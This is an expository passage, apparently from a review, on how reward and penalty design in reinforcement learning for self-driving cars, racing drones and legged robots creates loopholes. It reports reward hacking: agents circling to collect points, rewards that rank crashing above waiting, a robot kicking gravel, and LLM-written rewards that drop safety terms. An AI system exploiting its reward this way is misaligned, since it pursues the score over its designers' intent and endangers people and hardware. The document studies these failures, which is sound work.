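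A term that looks sensible can also fail the preference check. Suppose a taxi earns points for the share of the route it completes, as in CaRL. A taxi that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi.

Later work has not produced a comparable count for driving. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed several of the same papers in 2024 but did not run the eight checks. They found no other framework for validating reward functions, and objected that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the checking. It models the reward as a machine with a few states, and software searches for sequences of events that break a rule, such as the rule that nothing may compensate for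 lost safety reward. Designers can then fix the flaws before training starts.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) audits rewards that language models wrote for grid-world puzzles, which are much simpler than driving. One gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting the points and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

### Crashing against staying parked

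For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well to the halfway point and then crashes. They presume that everyone would prefer the parked car. The table shows six of the nine rewards they tested. The six come from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, the driving systems CIRL and LeTS-Drive, and papers by Chen et al., Wang et al. and Isele et al.

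| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Wang | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The printed total for the LeTS-Drive crash is −515.71, the formula's result for a collision at zero speed. At the speed Knox and colleagues assume, the formula gives −2,342, and their later results agree with that figure.

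In the CARLA reward, half a kilometre of progress earns 500 points, while a crash that leaves the car in the wrong lane deducts about 2, all for the lane position. Knox and colleagues assume that damage ranges from 0 to 1. Its weight is 0.00002, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Arriving safely scores best in every row, so the scores favor safe driving when a policy is capable of it. The flaw matters when the choice is between taking a risk and not going.

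### The indifference point

Let $S$ be the total reward for success, $C$ the total for a crash and $I$ the total for staying put. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $pS+(1-p)C$ on average. It is worthwhile when this exceeds $I$, and since $S$ is larger than $C$,

$$pS+(1-p)C>I\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{I-C}{S-C}$$

The fraction on the right is the indifference point. Rescaling the reward doesn't change it, so it allows comparisons between rewards on different scales.

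The gate and crash values from Romero and colleagues are $S=10$ and $C=-4$. If hovering earns nothing, the threshold is $4/14$, or about 29 per cent. A drone with a 30 per cent chance of getting through the gate scores higher on average by trying, although it would crash in seven attempts out of ten. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) has the same crash penalty but smaller gate rewards, with 1 point for a policy that receives the drone's state directly and up to 4 for one that uses camera images. The threshold is 80 per cent with a reward of 1 and 50 per cent with a reward of 4.

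These figures ignore progress and later rewards, which can greatly change the threshold. Romero and colleagues also give 1 point per metre of progress. A drone hovering 4 metres from the gate earns 4 points by flying up to it, which cancels the crash penalty, so the threshold falls to zero. If the drone could also fly up to the gate and stop, $I$ would rise by 4 points and the threshold would return to 29 per cent. If a slower, perfectly safe approach earned 9.5 points, the fast one would need a 96 per cent chance of success to match it.

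The formula also gives the crash penalty required for a chosen threshold. With $S=10$ and $I=0$, a threshold of 99 per cent requires a penalty of 990 points, and 99.9 per cent requires 9,990. The drone papers discussed earlier use penalties of at most 30 points.

For driving, Knox and colleagues convert the threshold into a distance. If $L$ is the length of a successful trip and a crash happens halfway, the distance per crash at the indifference point is

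$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L$$

The LeTS-Drive reward favours driving over waiting once more than 96.2 per cent of trips arrive, or about 25 arrivals per crash. Because trips are only 40 metres long, that threshold equals one crash every 1.02 kilometres. The Isele threshold is 83.5 per cent on a 20-metre path, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Under the other seven rewards, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked, so they favour driving however often the car crashes.

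LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine rewards, but Knox and colleagues calculate that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as acceptable under it. The crash rate for those drivers is a rough estimate from crashes reported to the police. One of the nine rewards is for a racing video game, where crashes matter much less.

The LeTS-Drive result depends heavily on the score for staying parked. Knox and colleagues assume that a parked car loses points for two minutes, for a total of −120. If staying parked scored 0 instead, no chance of success would be high enough to make driving the better choice, because even a perfect trip scores −31. The Isele result depends less on this score. The same change raises its threshold to 93 per cent, which is still only 0.26 kilometres per crash.

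One defence of small crash penalties is that an untrained policy can learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

They also suggest expressing every term in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $20 and the only possible accident kills one person, the trip is worthwhile when the chance of that accident is below about 1 in 580,000.

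### When ending the episode pays

Suppose each of a robot's next $N$ steps loses $c$ points, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and failing now costs $K$. Failing early is the better choice when

$$K<c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

The Chen reward deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle therefore loses as many points by waiting 10 seconds as by crashing. With the paper's discounting, that wait is a little over 11 seconds. A car that waits the full 50 seconds loses about 29 points after discounting, so it would score higher by driving into the obstacle at once.

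Legged robots can face the same choice. In the ANYmal time step worked through earlier, a second unwanted contact would bring the total to about −0.78 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot stuck in that position indefinitely would have a discounted loss of about 78 points. Falling over on purpose would score worse than staying stuck if the failure penalty were 200, but better if it were 50.

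*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the problem with a controller that has to keep a simulated pendulum upright. Episodes end if the pendulum tips more than 2 radians. When the controller only minimises costs, a new false optimum appears, in which it tips the pendulum over immediately to avoid further costs. A bonus for every step before the episode ends removes the false optimum, as does replacing the costs with rewards between 0 and 1.

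*DERAIL* (2020) reduces the problem to three states. An agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep moving if every step earns 1 point and leave if every step loses 1 point.

### Clipping the total at zero

Clipping each step's total at zero removes this incentive. If $R$ is the sum of a step's rewards and $P$ the sum of its penalties, the robot receives

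$$r=\max(0,\;R-P)$$

*SoloParkour* (2024) clips in this way and adds 0.5 points for each step survived. In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025), Kim, Acosta and colleagues use clipping for the two-legged robot Cassie because large penalties can destabilise learning. Their printed formula has "min" where the text requires "max".

Cassie can earn at most 1.5 points per step. It loses 1.5 points for hitting the terrain with the front of a foot and 1.5 for stepping on an edge. The next table leaves out the smaller penalties and is based on the assumption that these values already include the weights.

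| What happens in the step | Rewards | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect step | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Foot hits terrain | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Foot hits terrain and lands on an edge | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Foot hits terrain while walking badly | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |

Once the foot has hit the terrain, landing on an edge in the same step doesn't reduce the reward further. A violation can remove at most the reward the robot would otherwise have received for that step, which is 1.5 points for a perfect step but only 0.6 for a clumsy one. The penalty is therefore weakest when the robot is already walking badly. A violation that lasts ten steps still removes ten steps of reward, so longer violations are penalized more even when more severe ones aren't.

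Constraints that work through termination can have a related problem, because a violation can shrink the penalties for the same step. In *CaT* (2024), short for Constraints as Terminations, a violation cuts off future reward with a probability $\delta$ that rises with the violation's size. The method uses a probability because always ending the episode would teach the robot little about how to recover. But it also multiplies the current step's reward, including its penalties, by $1-\delta$. Suppose a motor under strain incurs a 2-point penalty with no violation. If more strain doubles the penalty to 4 points but raises $\delta$ to 0.75, the penalty counts as only 1 point.

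*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw and proposes writing each such term as a reward that is never negative. If the extra strain lowers a reward from 0.8 to 0.4, multiplying it by 0.25 lowers it further, to 0.1. In both versions the robot also loses future reward when it commits a violation, so violations don't necessarily raise its total reward even under the original penalty.

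### Equal sums, different peaks

Adding up squared torques over time hides peaks, just as adding them up across joints does. A motor that applies 20 newton-metres for 25 steps has a total of $25\times20^2=10{,}000$. A motor that applies no torque for 24 steps and then 100 newton-metres for one step has the same total, but five times the peak torque.

If a penalty adds up the $q$-th power of the load over $N$ steps, a single spike can be $N^{1/q}$ times as high as a steady load for the same total penalty. Over 25 steps, that is 25 times as high for a plain sum, 5 times for squares and 2.2 times for fourth powers. The ANYmal-D penalty on foot force is a plain sum of the force in excess of 700 newtons. Ten footfalls of 800 newtons therefore get the same penalty as one of 1,700 and nine below 700, although the single hard landing may be the one that cracks a part.

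The bounded rewards that help against early termination make this problem worse. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* notes that they tolerate brief deviations better than sums of squares do. An error of 10 adds 100 to a sum of squares, but it lowers a reward of $e^{-x^2}$ by at most 1, almost exactly as much as an error of 3 does.

A constraint on an average, such as the one Ishihara and colleagues use, can also miss a spike. Without discounting, a limit of 400 on average squared torque would allow both motors in the example. Engineers who want to prevent the spike have to limit the torque at every step or penalise the highest value in the episode.

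### Harm that comes late

If a harm carries a penalty of $H$ points and occurs $k$ steps from now, it counts as $\gamma^kH$ in training. The effect depends on the discount factor and the length of a step, which is one reason Knox and colleagues want papers to report both.

| Policy | Discount per step | Step length | Delay that halves a penalty | Weight after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
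| Verraest and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.011 s | 2.6 s | 26% |
| Chen | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 28 s | 88% |

CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting another vehicle. Even an emergency stop from 60 km/h takes about 2 seconds, and discounting reduces the penalty for a crash that far ahead to 12 points. The car earns 60 points per step at that speed, and losing that reward after the crash adds about 73 points, also discounted, so most of the deterrent comes from the lost reward. The totals in the crash comparison leave discounting out because Knox and colleagues regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of the task.

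Discounting can also make a robot delay its task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot receives its main reward at the end of the episode, while penalties accumulate along the way and are larger when it walks. Because discounting shrinks later penalties, the robot scores higher by putting off walking as long as possible, so the designers added a penalty for stalling.

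Suppose such a robot has 300 steps to reach its target and a discount factor of 0.99. If it walks steadily for the first 100 steps at a penalty of 0.1 per step, its total discounted penalty is 6.3. If it stands still and then rushes through the last 50 steps at a penalty of 0.4 per step, the total is only 1.3. Without discounting, the totals are 10 for the steady walk and 20 for the rush.

Discounting gives almost no weight to damage that takes minutes to develop. At 50 steps per second and the same discount factor, a gearbox failure ten minutes away has a weight of about $10^{-131}$, so no realistic penalty would be large enough to matter.

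### If the trained policy behaves well

These implications may matter less if the finished policy behaves well. The policy normally runs without the reward function, and ranking crashing above staying parked has no effect on a car that never has the option of staying parked. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that designers had noticed policies exploiting such loopholes and adjusted their rewards until it stopped.

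Testing shows only how a robot behaves in the situations tested. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers choose a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may lead to bad behaviour in new ones, such as on unfamiliar terrain. They propose that a robot treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted and plan cautiously where that evidence is weak. Knox and colleagues add that designers tune a reward to one learning algorithm and probably train for longer once they have settled on the reward. The longer training could then expose flaws that did not appear in shorter runs.

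People may also misjudge the behaviour they see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested rewards written by language models, including one for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. The policy scored at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of its authors also watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks but only 0.36 for tasks that assist people, where success depends on hard-to-see factors such as contact force. The study was small and done in simulation, but a video of a real robot wouldn't show the force either.

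### If a constraint replaces the penalty

Another reply is that engineers should turn serious penalties into constraints. This does remove the trade between penalty and reward. If a drone may attempt a gate only when its chance of crashing is below 1 per cent, raising the gate reward from 10 points to 1,000 doesn't change which attempts it may make.

A constraint still applies only to the quantity that engineers chose to measure. A rule against all shank contact on ANYmal-D would allow the robot to hit its thighs on a rock and would prevent it from using its knees for support when that helps.

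A poor proxy can be more dangerous as a constraint than as a penalty. When nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² is applied as a penalty, a car can brake at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian and lose a few points. If the limit were a constraint, the car could brake no harder than 4.05 m/s², and its stopping distance from 50 km/h would increase from 12 metres to 24, not counting reaction time.

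## Experiments that change the cost and measure the behaviour

An engineer can calculate that a reward ranks a crash above a long wait, but needs an experiment to find out how a robot trained on that reward behaves. The usual experiment is to change one part of the cost, train again and compare the results. Most of the controlled comparisons took place in simulation, and the hardware tests that followed usually covered fewer methods and measurements.

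### Eleven constraints in place of penalties

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly. They replaced most of the other usual terms for legged robots with 11 constraints. Six limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range of angle, velocity or torque, or the robot touching the ground with anything but its feet. The other five limit an average, such as the average speed at which the feet slip.

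The cost for joint angles is the share of joints outside their range, and its average must stay below 0.025. On a robot with 12 joints, one joint may therefore spend almost 30 per cent of the time out of range if the other eleven never leave theirs. The cost does not depend on how far out of range the joint goes. The costs for joint velocity and torque work the same way.

To enforce the limits, the training algorithm maximises

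$$R+\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{11}\log\left(d_k-C_k\right)$$

where $R$ is the expected total reward, $C_k$ is the expected cost for constraint $k$, $d_k$ is its limit and $t$ is a setting that controls how sharply the limits act. The logarithm hardly changes while a cost is far below its limit, but falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches it. An untrained robot breaks many limits, and a negative number has no logarithm, so the algorithm temporarily moves each broken limit to just above the current cost. If joints are out of range 30 per cent of the time, the temporary limit is 30.05 per cent. The limit then follows the policy down until it reaches 2.5 per cent.

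In simulation, seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms learned to walk within all their limits. Doubling the weight on torque or smoothness caused no violations, whereas changing one weight in an ordinary sum can upset its balance with all the others. Staying within the limits still depended on the algorithm's settings. When Kim and colleagues made the setting $t$ ten times larger, unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

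The hardware test on Raibo, a four-legged robot, covered only the three joint limits, because the robot's sensors don't measure the rest directly. Over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the costs were 0.007 for angle, 0.001 for velocity and 0.002 for torque. The angle figure is equivalent to one joint being out of range for about two minutes. That isn't necessarily dangerous, since engineers can set the range narrower than the joint's physical one.

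Kim and colleagues also compared how much tuning penalties and constraints required, starting from a simulated robot that bumped its body, let its feet slip and didn't trot. With penalties, they needed nine rounds of training to correct the three faults. They raised the contact weight from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000, and did the same for slipping. The robot then followed its speed command less well, so they had to lower the slip weight again. With constraints, they needed three rounds, one per fault, and the finished robot slipped slightly less and followed its speed command slightly better. This is a single tuning history, recorded by the people who developed the method, and an engineer who started with better weights would have needed fewer rounds.

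### Limits too strict to learn from

In *CaT*, where a violation cuts off future reward with probability $\delta$, the formula for that probability is

$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\left(\frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $v_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. $p_i$ is 1 for hard constraints, which cover knee and body collisions and foot forces above 50 newtons. For the other constraints, $p_i$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

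Suppose $p_i$ is 0.25 and a motor exceeds its torque limit by half the largest recent violation, $v_i^{\max}$. Then $\delta$ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of all its reward from that step on. If it does this for ten steps in a row, it keeps about 26 per cent of the reward that follows. As training reduces the worst violations, $v_i^{\max}$ shrinks and the same excess torque removes a larger share of the reward.

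The test robot was Solo-12, a light four-legged machine whose motor torques should stay below 3 newton-metres. In simulation, the *CaT* team tried setting $p_i$ to 1 for every constraint. The robot learned nothing and its reward was zero. The reward was also zero in a version where any violation ended all future reward. The team suspects that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a signal that would help it improve. With the mixture of hard and soft constraints, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With a rival constraint method, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time.

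The team then ran three versions on the real robot, with 160 attempts each at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body.

| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Commanded speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style limits active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Style limits, such as keeping the body level, suit a flat floor but conflict with climbing. When the team enforced them everywhere, the robot failed more often and exceeded its torque limit about seven times as often as the first version. The second version climbed stairs sideways in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 42.5 per cent for the first, which often didn't attempt them, but it produced more excess torque. Engineers who use constraints therefore still trade the task against the hardware, through their choice of $p_i$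 and of what to treat as a constraint.

### Weights that change near the limit

Limits that hold only at the end of training are enough if the robot trains in simulation. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, wanted to train a 60-kilogram Unitree B1 on the real floor, where a fall during practice could wreck it. Their method, ROGER, keeps the penalties but changes their weights continuously. The robot earns reward for forward speed and loses it for roll and pitch, each with a threshold of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. At each step the software computes

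$$\Delta=\min\left(\left(\frac{\text{roll}}{0.2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{pitch}}{0.2}\right)^2,\;1\right)$$

from tilt estimates that allow for the random variation between practice runs. The weight on speed is $1-\Delta$. The two penalties share the remaining $\Delta$ in proportion to their squared terms.

With a roll of 0.1 radians and a pitch of 0.05, $\Delta$ is about 0.31. The weights are 0.69 on speed, 0.25 on roll and 0.06 on pitch. If either angle reaches 0.2 radians, the weight on speed falls to zero, so going faster no longer increases the reward.

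In simulation, ROGER broke a limit once in 50,000 training steps. Two other methods were about as safe. A fixed penalty, which the researchers tuned by searching over many values, broke a limit three times in 25,000 steps, and an adaptive method called CRPO never did. The robot moved faster with ROGER, reaching 0.6 metres per second compared with about 0.3 with the other two. Without any penalty, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees.

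The real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each. It never fell, stayed within its tilt limits and reached about 0.3 metres per second. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained it inside a wheeled support frame with slack ropes, set up so that the frame wouldn't help it balance. They didn't repeat the hardware test with the fixed penalty or CRPO, so the comparison between methods comes only from simulation.

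### Constraints against well-tuned penalties

Engineers most need to know how constraints compare with well-tuned penalties. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on the Unitree G1 humanoid in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. Their method, DeCap, builds on CaT but sets much tighter limits for the upper body than for the lower body. It limits joint acceleration to 20 radians per second squared in the upper body and 600 in the lower. DeCap also begins to cut future reward when a joint reaches 70 per cent of its limit.

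The next table shows the percentage of time steps in their simulations when at least one joint exceeded its limit. The simple penalty covers only the action rate, while the tuned version also penalises changes in that rate.

| Method | Upper-body acceleration | Lower-body acceleration | Upper-body action rate | Lower-body action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 7.90 | 5.10 | 6.20 | 6.80 |
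| Tuned penalties | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| CaT | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| DeCap | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Policies trained with tuned penalties broke the limits less often than those trained with CaT on three of the four measures, so a constraint doesn't automatically give better compliance than a penalty. The comparison isn't quite fair to CaT, because Panchal and colleagues applied the looser lower-body limits to the whole robot when they trained with it. DeCap did best or equal best on all four measures, with about the same speed-tracking error as the tuned penalties. But it was the only method that treated the arms and legs separately. Without a test of penalties stricter for the arms, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from using constraints.

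A stricter setting cut DeCap's violations to 0.05 per cent or less, but raised the speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. When the researchers made the method react at 50 per cent of each limit, training collapsed and violations rose to as much as 4 per cent.

In three walks per method on the real G1, upper-body acceleration averaged 3.82 radians per second squared with tuned penalties, 3.77 with CaT and 1.75 with DeCap. The legs moved almost equally smoothly under all three methods.

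Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue for constraints on the more practical ground that engineers can set them in physical units. A torque limit in newton-metres means the same thing whatever the other terms are, whereas the effect of a weight of 0.0001 depends on those terms.

### Harm outside the list

All these experiments count violations of limits that the researchers thought to list, so they can miss other harmful behaviour. When the B1 trained on loose gravel, it learned to kick the top layer away to clear a path. Its reward covered speed, roll and pitch, so kicking gravel counted as a success. Nobody was hurt, but the gait would have scored just as well beside a parked car or a child.

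The limits may also have little to do with damage. Panchal and colleagues derived theirs from the motion of an existing walking policy, and set the upper-body torque limit at 4 newton-metres because the arms need little torque for balance. A violation therefore means the arms moved more than necessary, but the torque may still be far below what would break a shoulder. None of these studies limits motor temperature, accumulated wear or force on a person.

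One remedy is to measure something that the training didn't target. Panchal and colleagues fitted motion sensors to the G1's head, torso and wrist and walked it over carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. DeCap produced the least shaking at all three places on every surface. This is better evidence than the violation rates alone because the sensors measured how the body moved, though someone still had to suspect that shaking mattered.

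### Leaving out a penalty

Kim and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested eleven constraints, left out each of two penalties from the Cassie footstep planner described earlier. Without the penalty for stepping on edges, the robot placed its feet near the edges of stairs and often slipped. Stepping there also damaged its map of the ground. The software corrects drift by comparing the height of the standing foot with the height of the map beneath it, then shifting the whole map by the difference. Near an edge, a small sideways error can presumably make it compare the foot with the wrong stair.

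Without the penalty for hitting terrain, Cassie learned to feel for a stair with its toe before stepping up. This is a sensible way to find a step and was safe in simulation, but on the real robot it led to "hardware failures". Kim and colleagues don't say whether that means falls during tests or broken parts, and they give no numbers for either ablation. Their observations therefore help explain what the terms do, but can't show how large the penalties need to be.

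The SkyDreamer drone did well without a collision penalty, probably because a crash ended its episode. Cassie's episode didn't end just because a toe touched a stair, so without the penalty Cassie could bump the stair and keep collecting reward.

The full reward didn't eliminate hard impacts either. Its collision penalty doesn't depend on the force of the impact. In simulation, policies trained with both penalties hit the stairs with more than 1,000 newtons about 0.11 to 0.15 times per episode, compared with 0.48 for a model predictive planner. Between 28 and 39 per cent of the learned policies' hard impacts led to a fall within two seconds. On real outdoor stairs, the better policy climbed at most four steps before failing.

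### A different objective for the same drone

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, changed the whole objective, comparing three ways of flying a racing drone around the same track. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest flight in advance and penalises the drone's distance from where it should be at each moment. Contouring control also follows a planned path, but lets the drone choose its timing and rewards distance covered. The third method trains a policy on progress towards the next gate, with a small penalty for rotation, a 10-point penalty for a collision and a 10-point reward for finishing.

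| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% of flights completed | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking produced the fastest laps in the simulator that matched the physics assumed in its plan. It failed everywhere else, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch. If the drone falls behind schedule, the cost pulls it towards where it should already be, even if cutting the corner makes it hit a gate. Earlier researchers had completed every real flight by reserving some thrust for corrections, but their laps took 6.12 seconds.

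The learned policy differs from the other two methods in both its objective and its optimiser, so Song and colleagues ran two experiments in simulation to separate the two effects. In one, they trained a policy on the same tracking cost as the model predictive controller. The policy followed the path less accurately than the controller, so reinforcement learning wasn't the better optimiser. In the other, they used reinforcement learning to train one policy on gate progress and another on tracking. In the realistic simulator, the gate-progress policy passed every gate and the tracking policy failed.

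Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it could use a better objective. Their experiments support this for one task and one track, but they don't show which part of the objective helped. The progress objective includes a 10-point penalty for hitting a gate, while the tracking cost has no such term. Testing the progress objective without the penalty would have separated the effect of rewarding progress from the effect of penalising collisions.

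The drone still took risks under the better objective. In a later test with a more powerful drone, the learned policy completed all 15 laps and reached 108 kilometres per hour. It also flew closer to the gate edges than three professional pilots did. Cameras around the arena gave it a nearly perfect position estimate, and with a less accurate estimate the same margins could have caused crashes.

### Who writes the reward

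When Knox and colleagues did their audit, they knew of no research into the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied experts who design rewards this way. The paper's subtitle names two problems, overfitting and invalid task specifications. Designers overfit when they settle on a reward that works with one learning algorithm and its settings but may work badly with another. A task specification is invalid when the behaviour that scores best isn't the intended task, as with the agent that collected points by walking in circles.

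Language models can now do the trial and error of designing rewards. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 write several rewards as code, trained a policy on each and scored the policies in simulation. GPT-4 then used the scores to write new rewards, and the cycle repeated. An earlier system, Eureka, worked the same way, but its search tended to favour rewards without safety terms, because a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors. For *DrEureka*, Ma and colleagues added an instruction to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task.

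They tested the resulting policies on a real Unitree Go1, which had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. Most of the training runs used domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties in the simulator so the policy can cope with errors in the simulated values.

| Reward | Randomised physics | Average speed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0 m/s | 0 m |
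| GPT-4, safety instruction | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | GPT-4, with tested ranges as a guide | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | GPT-4, without that guide | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Human | Human | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because neither policy was trained with randomised physics. The robot walked most of the track with the safety instruction and didn't move forward at all without it. But each row tests one reward from a search with random variation, so another run of either search might have produced a better or worse one. Speed and distance are also indirect measures of safety, since a robot could complete the track while straining its motors.

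The fourth row shows that a safety instruction doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. The reward was the same as in the two rows above it, but 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the robot's motors. The cause was the range of simulated physics, which GPT-4 had chosen without guidance. The safety instruction went to GPT-4, but the search still ranked candidate rewards by how well their policies performed the task in simulation, so a reward with weak safety terms could be selected.

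Later systems change how the language model searches for rewards or what feedback it receives. REvolve uses human feedback to evolve its rewards, RF-Agent organises the search as a tree, and *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards that produce the behaviour a user specifies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a check that could apply to any of these systems. It measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, although the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. People also have to know what a robot did before they can rank its behaviour, and a video may not show how hard it pressed, as with the simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch.

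## Laboratory robots that scored well and broke or became unsafe

Engineers add some cost terms to a reward only after a real robot overheats, breaks or falls over. Papers usually mention these failures in a sentence or two to justify the term, and rarely report how many times they occurred. The accounts are still useful because the people who designed the reward also saw its effect on the robot.

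### Overheated motors on a racing drone

An early MonoRace policy overheated the drone's motors. According to Bahnam and colleagues, it used "bang-bang" control, which means that it switched the motors almost entirely between their minimum and maximum commands. A reward for speed encourages this, because the quickest way to change direction is usually full thrust one way and then full thrust another. The team responded with a penalty on large changes in the motor commands:

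$$p=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{4}\max\left(\left|u_i[k]-u_i[k-1]\right|-u_{\text{free}},\;0\right)$$

Here $u_i[k]$ is the command to motor $i$ at step $k$, and $u_{\text{free}}$ is the largest change that costs nothing.

| Policy | Weight λ | Free change |
|---|---|---|
| M16 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| M17 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| M18, M19, M22, M23 | 0 | not used |

If commands run from 0 to 1, M17 loses 0.014 points for swinging all four motors from one extreme to the other, as much as it earns for 1.4 centimetres of progress. M16 loses 0.2 points for the same swing. If it did this at every simulated step, it would lose about 20 points a second, half of what it earns by passing gates. But M16 could switch a motor between 25 and 75 per cent at every step without a penalty.

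The team also tried penalising low commands, with a weight of 0.01 in M19, but found the penalty on changes more effective. They call that penalty their primary method for restraining the motors, yet four of the six competition policies don't use it, including M23, the most reliable. Perhaps the slower policies never worked the motors hard enough to need it, but the paper gives no motor temperatures for any policy.

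### Overloaded sensors and cables

Fast flight also pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, which corrupted the position estimate and caused two crashes. Thrust reached at most 7 times gravity, and vibration and sensor noise accounted for the rest. Beyond the limit, the readings became erratic instead of staying at 16, which made the fault hard to detect. Most of these failures happened during a split-S, a manoeuvre in which the drone passes through one gate and dives back through another directly below it.

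When the measured acceleration differs by more than 22 m/s² from the value predicted by a model of the drone, the corrected estimator uses the prediction instead. M17 crashed in two of four flights before the change and completed three in a row after it. That is weak evidence on its own that the correction worked, because a drone that still crashed half the time would complete three flights in a row one time in eight. The team also ran the corrected software on a recording of a crash, and it traced the drone's path into the gate, which gives the correction some further support.

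High thrust also bent the long camera cables until they touched other components, and the interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten flights. The drone crashed in two of those flights. The team later fixed this in the hardware. The reward had no term for cable strain either. A penalty on hard acceleration might have prevented both faults, but it would also have slowed the drone.

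### Broken knees on soccer robots

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind trained the Robotis OP3, a 51-centimetre, 3.5-kilogram humanoid, to play one-on-one soccer. The full reward gave 1,000 points for scoring a goal and deducted 1,000 for conceding one. It also gave small amounts at each step for running forward and for approaching the ball. With the final policy, the robot walked almost three times as fast as it did with its standard scripted controller. During development, though, energetic gaits and kicks often broke gears in the knees because of the stress when a foot struck the ground or the ball.

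The team added a penalty, weighted at 0.01, on knee torque peaks above 5 newton-metres. The simulated motor can produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so the penalty responds to loads that reach the knee from outside. An ordinary penalty on motor torque would never count more than 4.1 newton-metres, however hard the foot landed.

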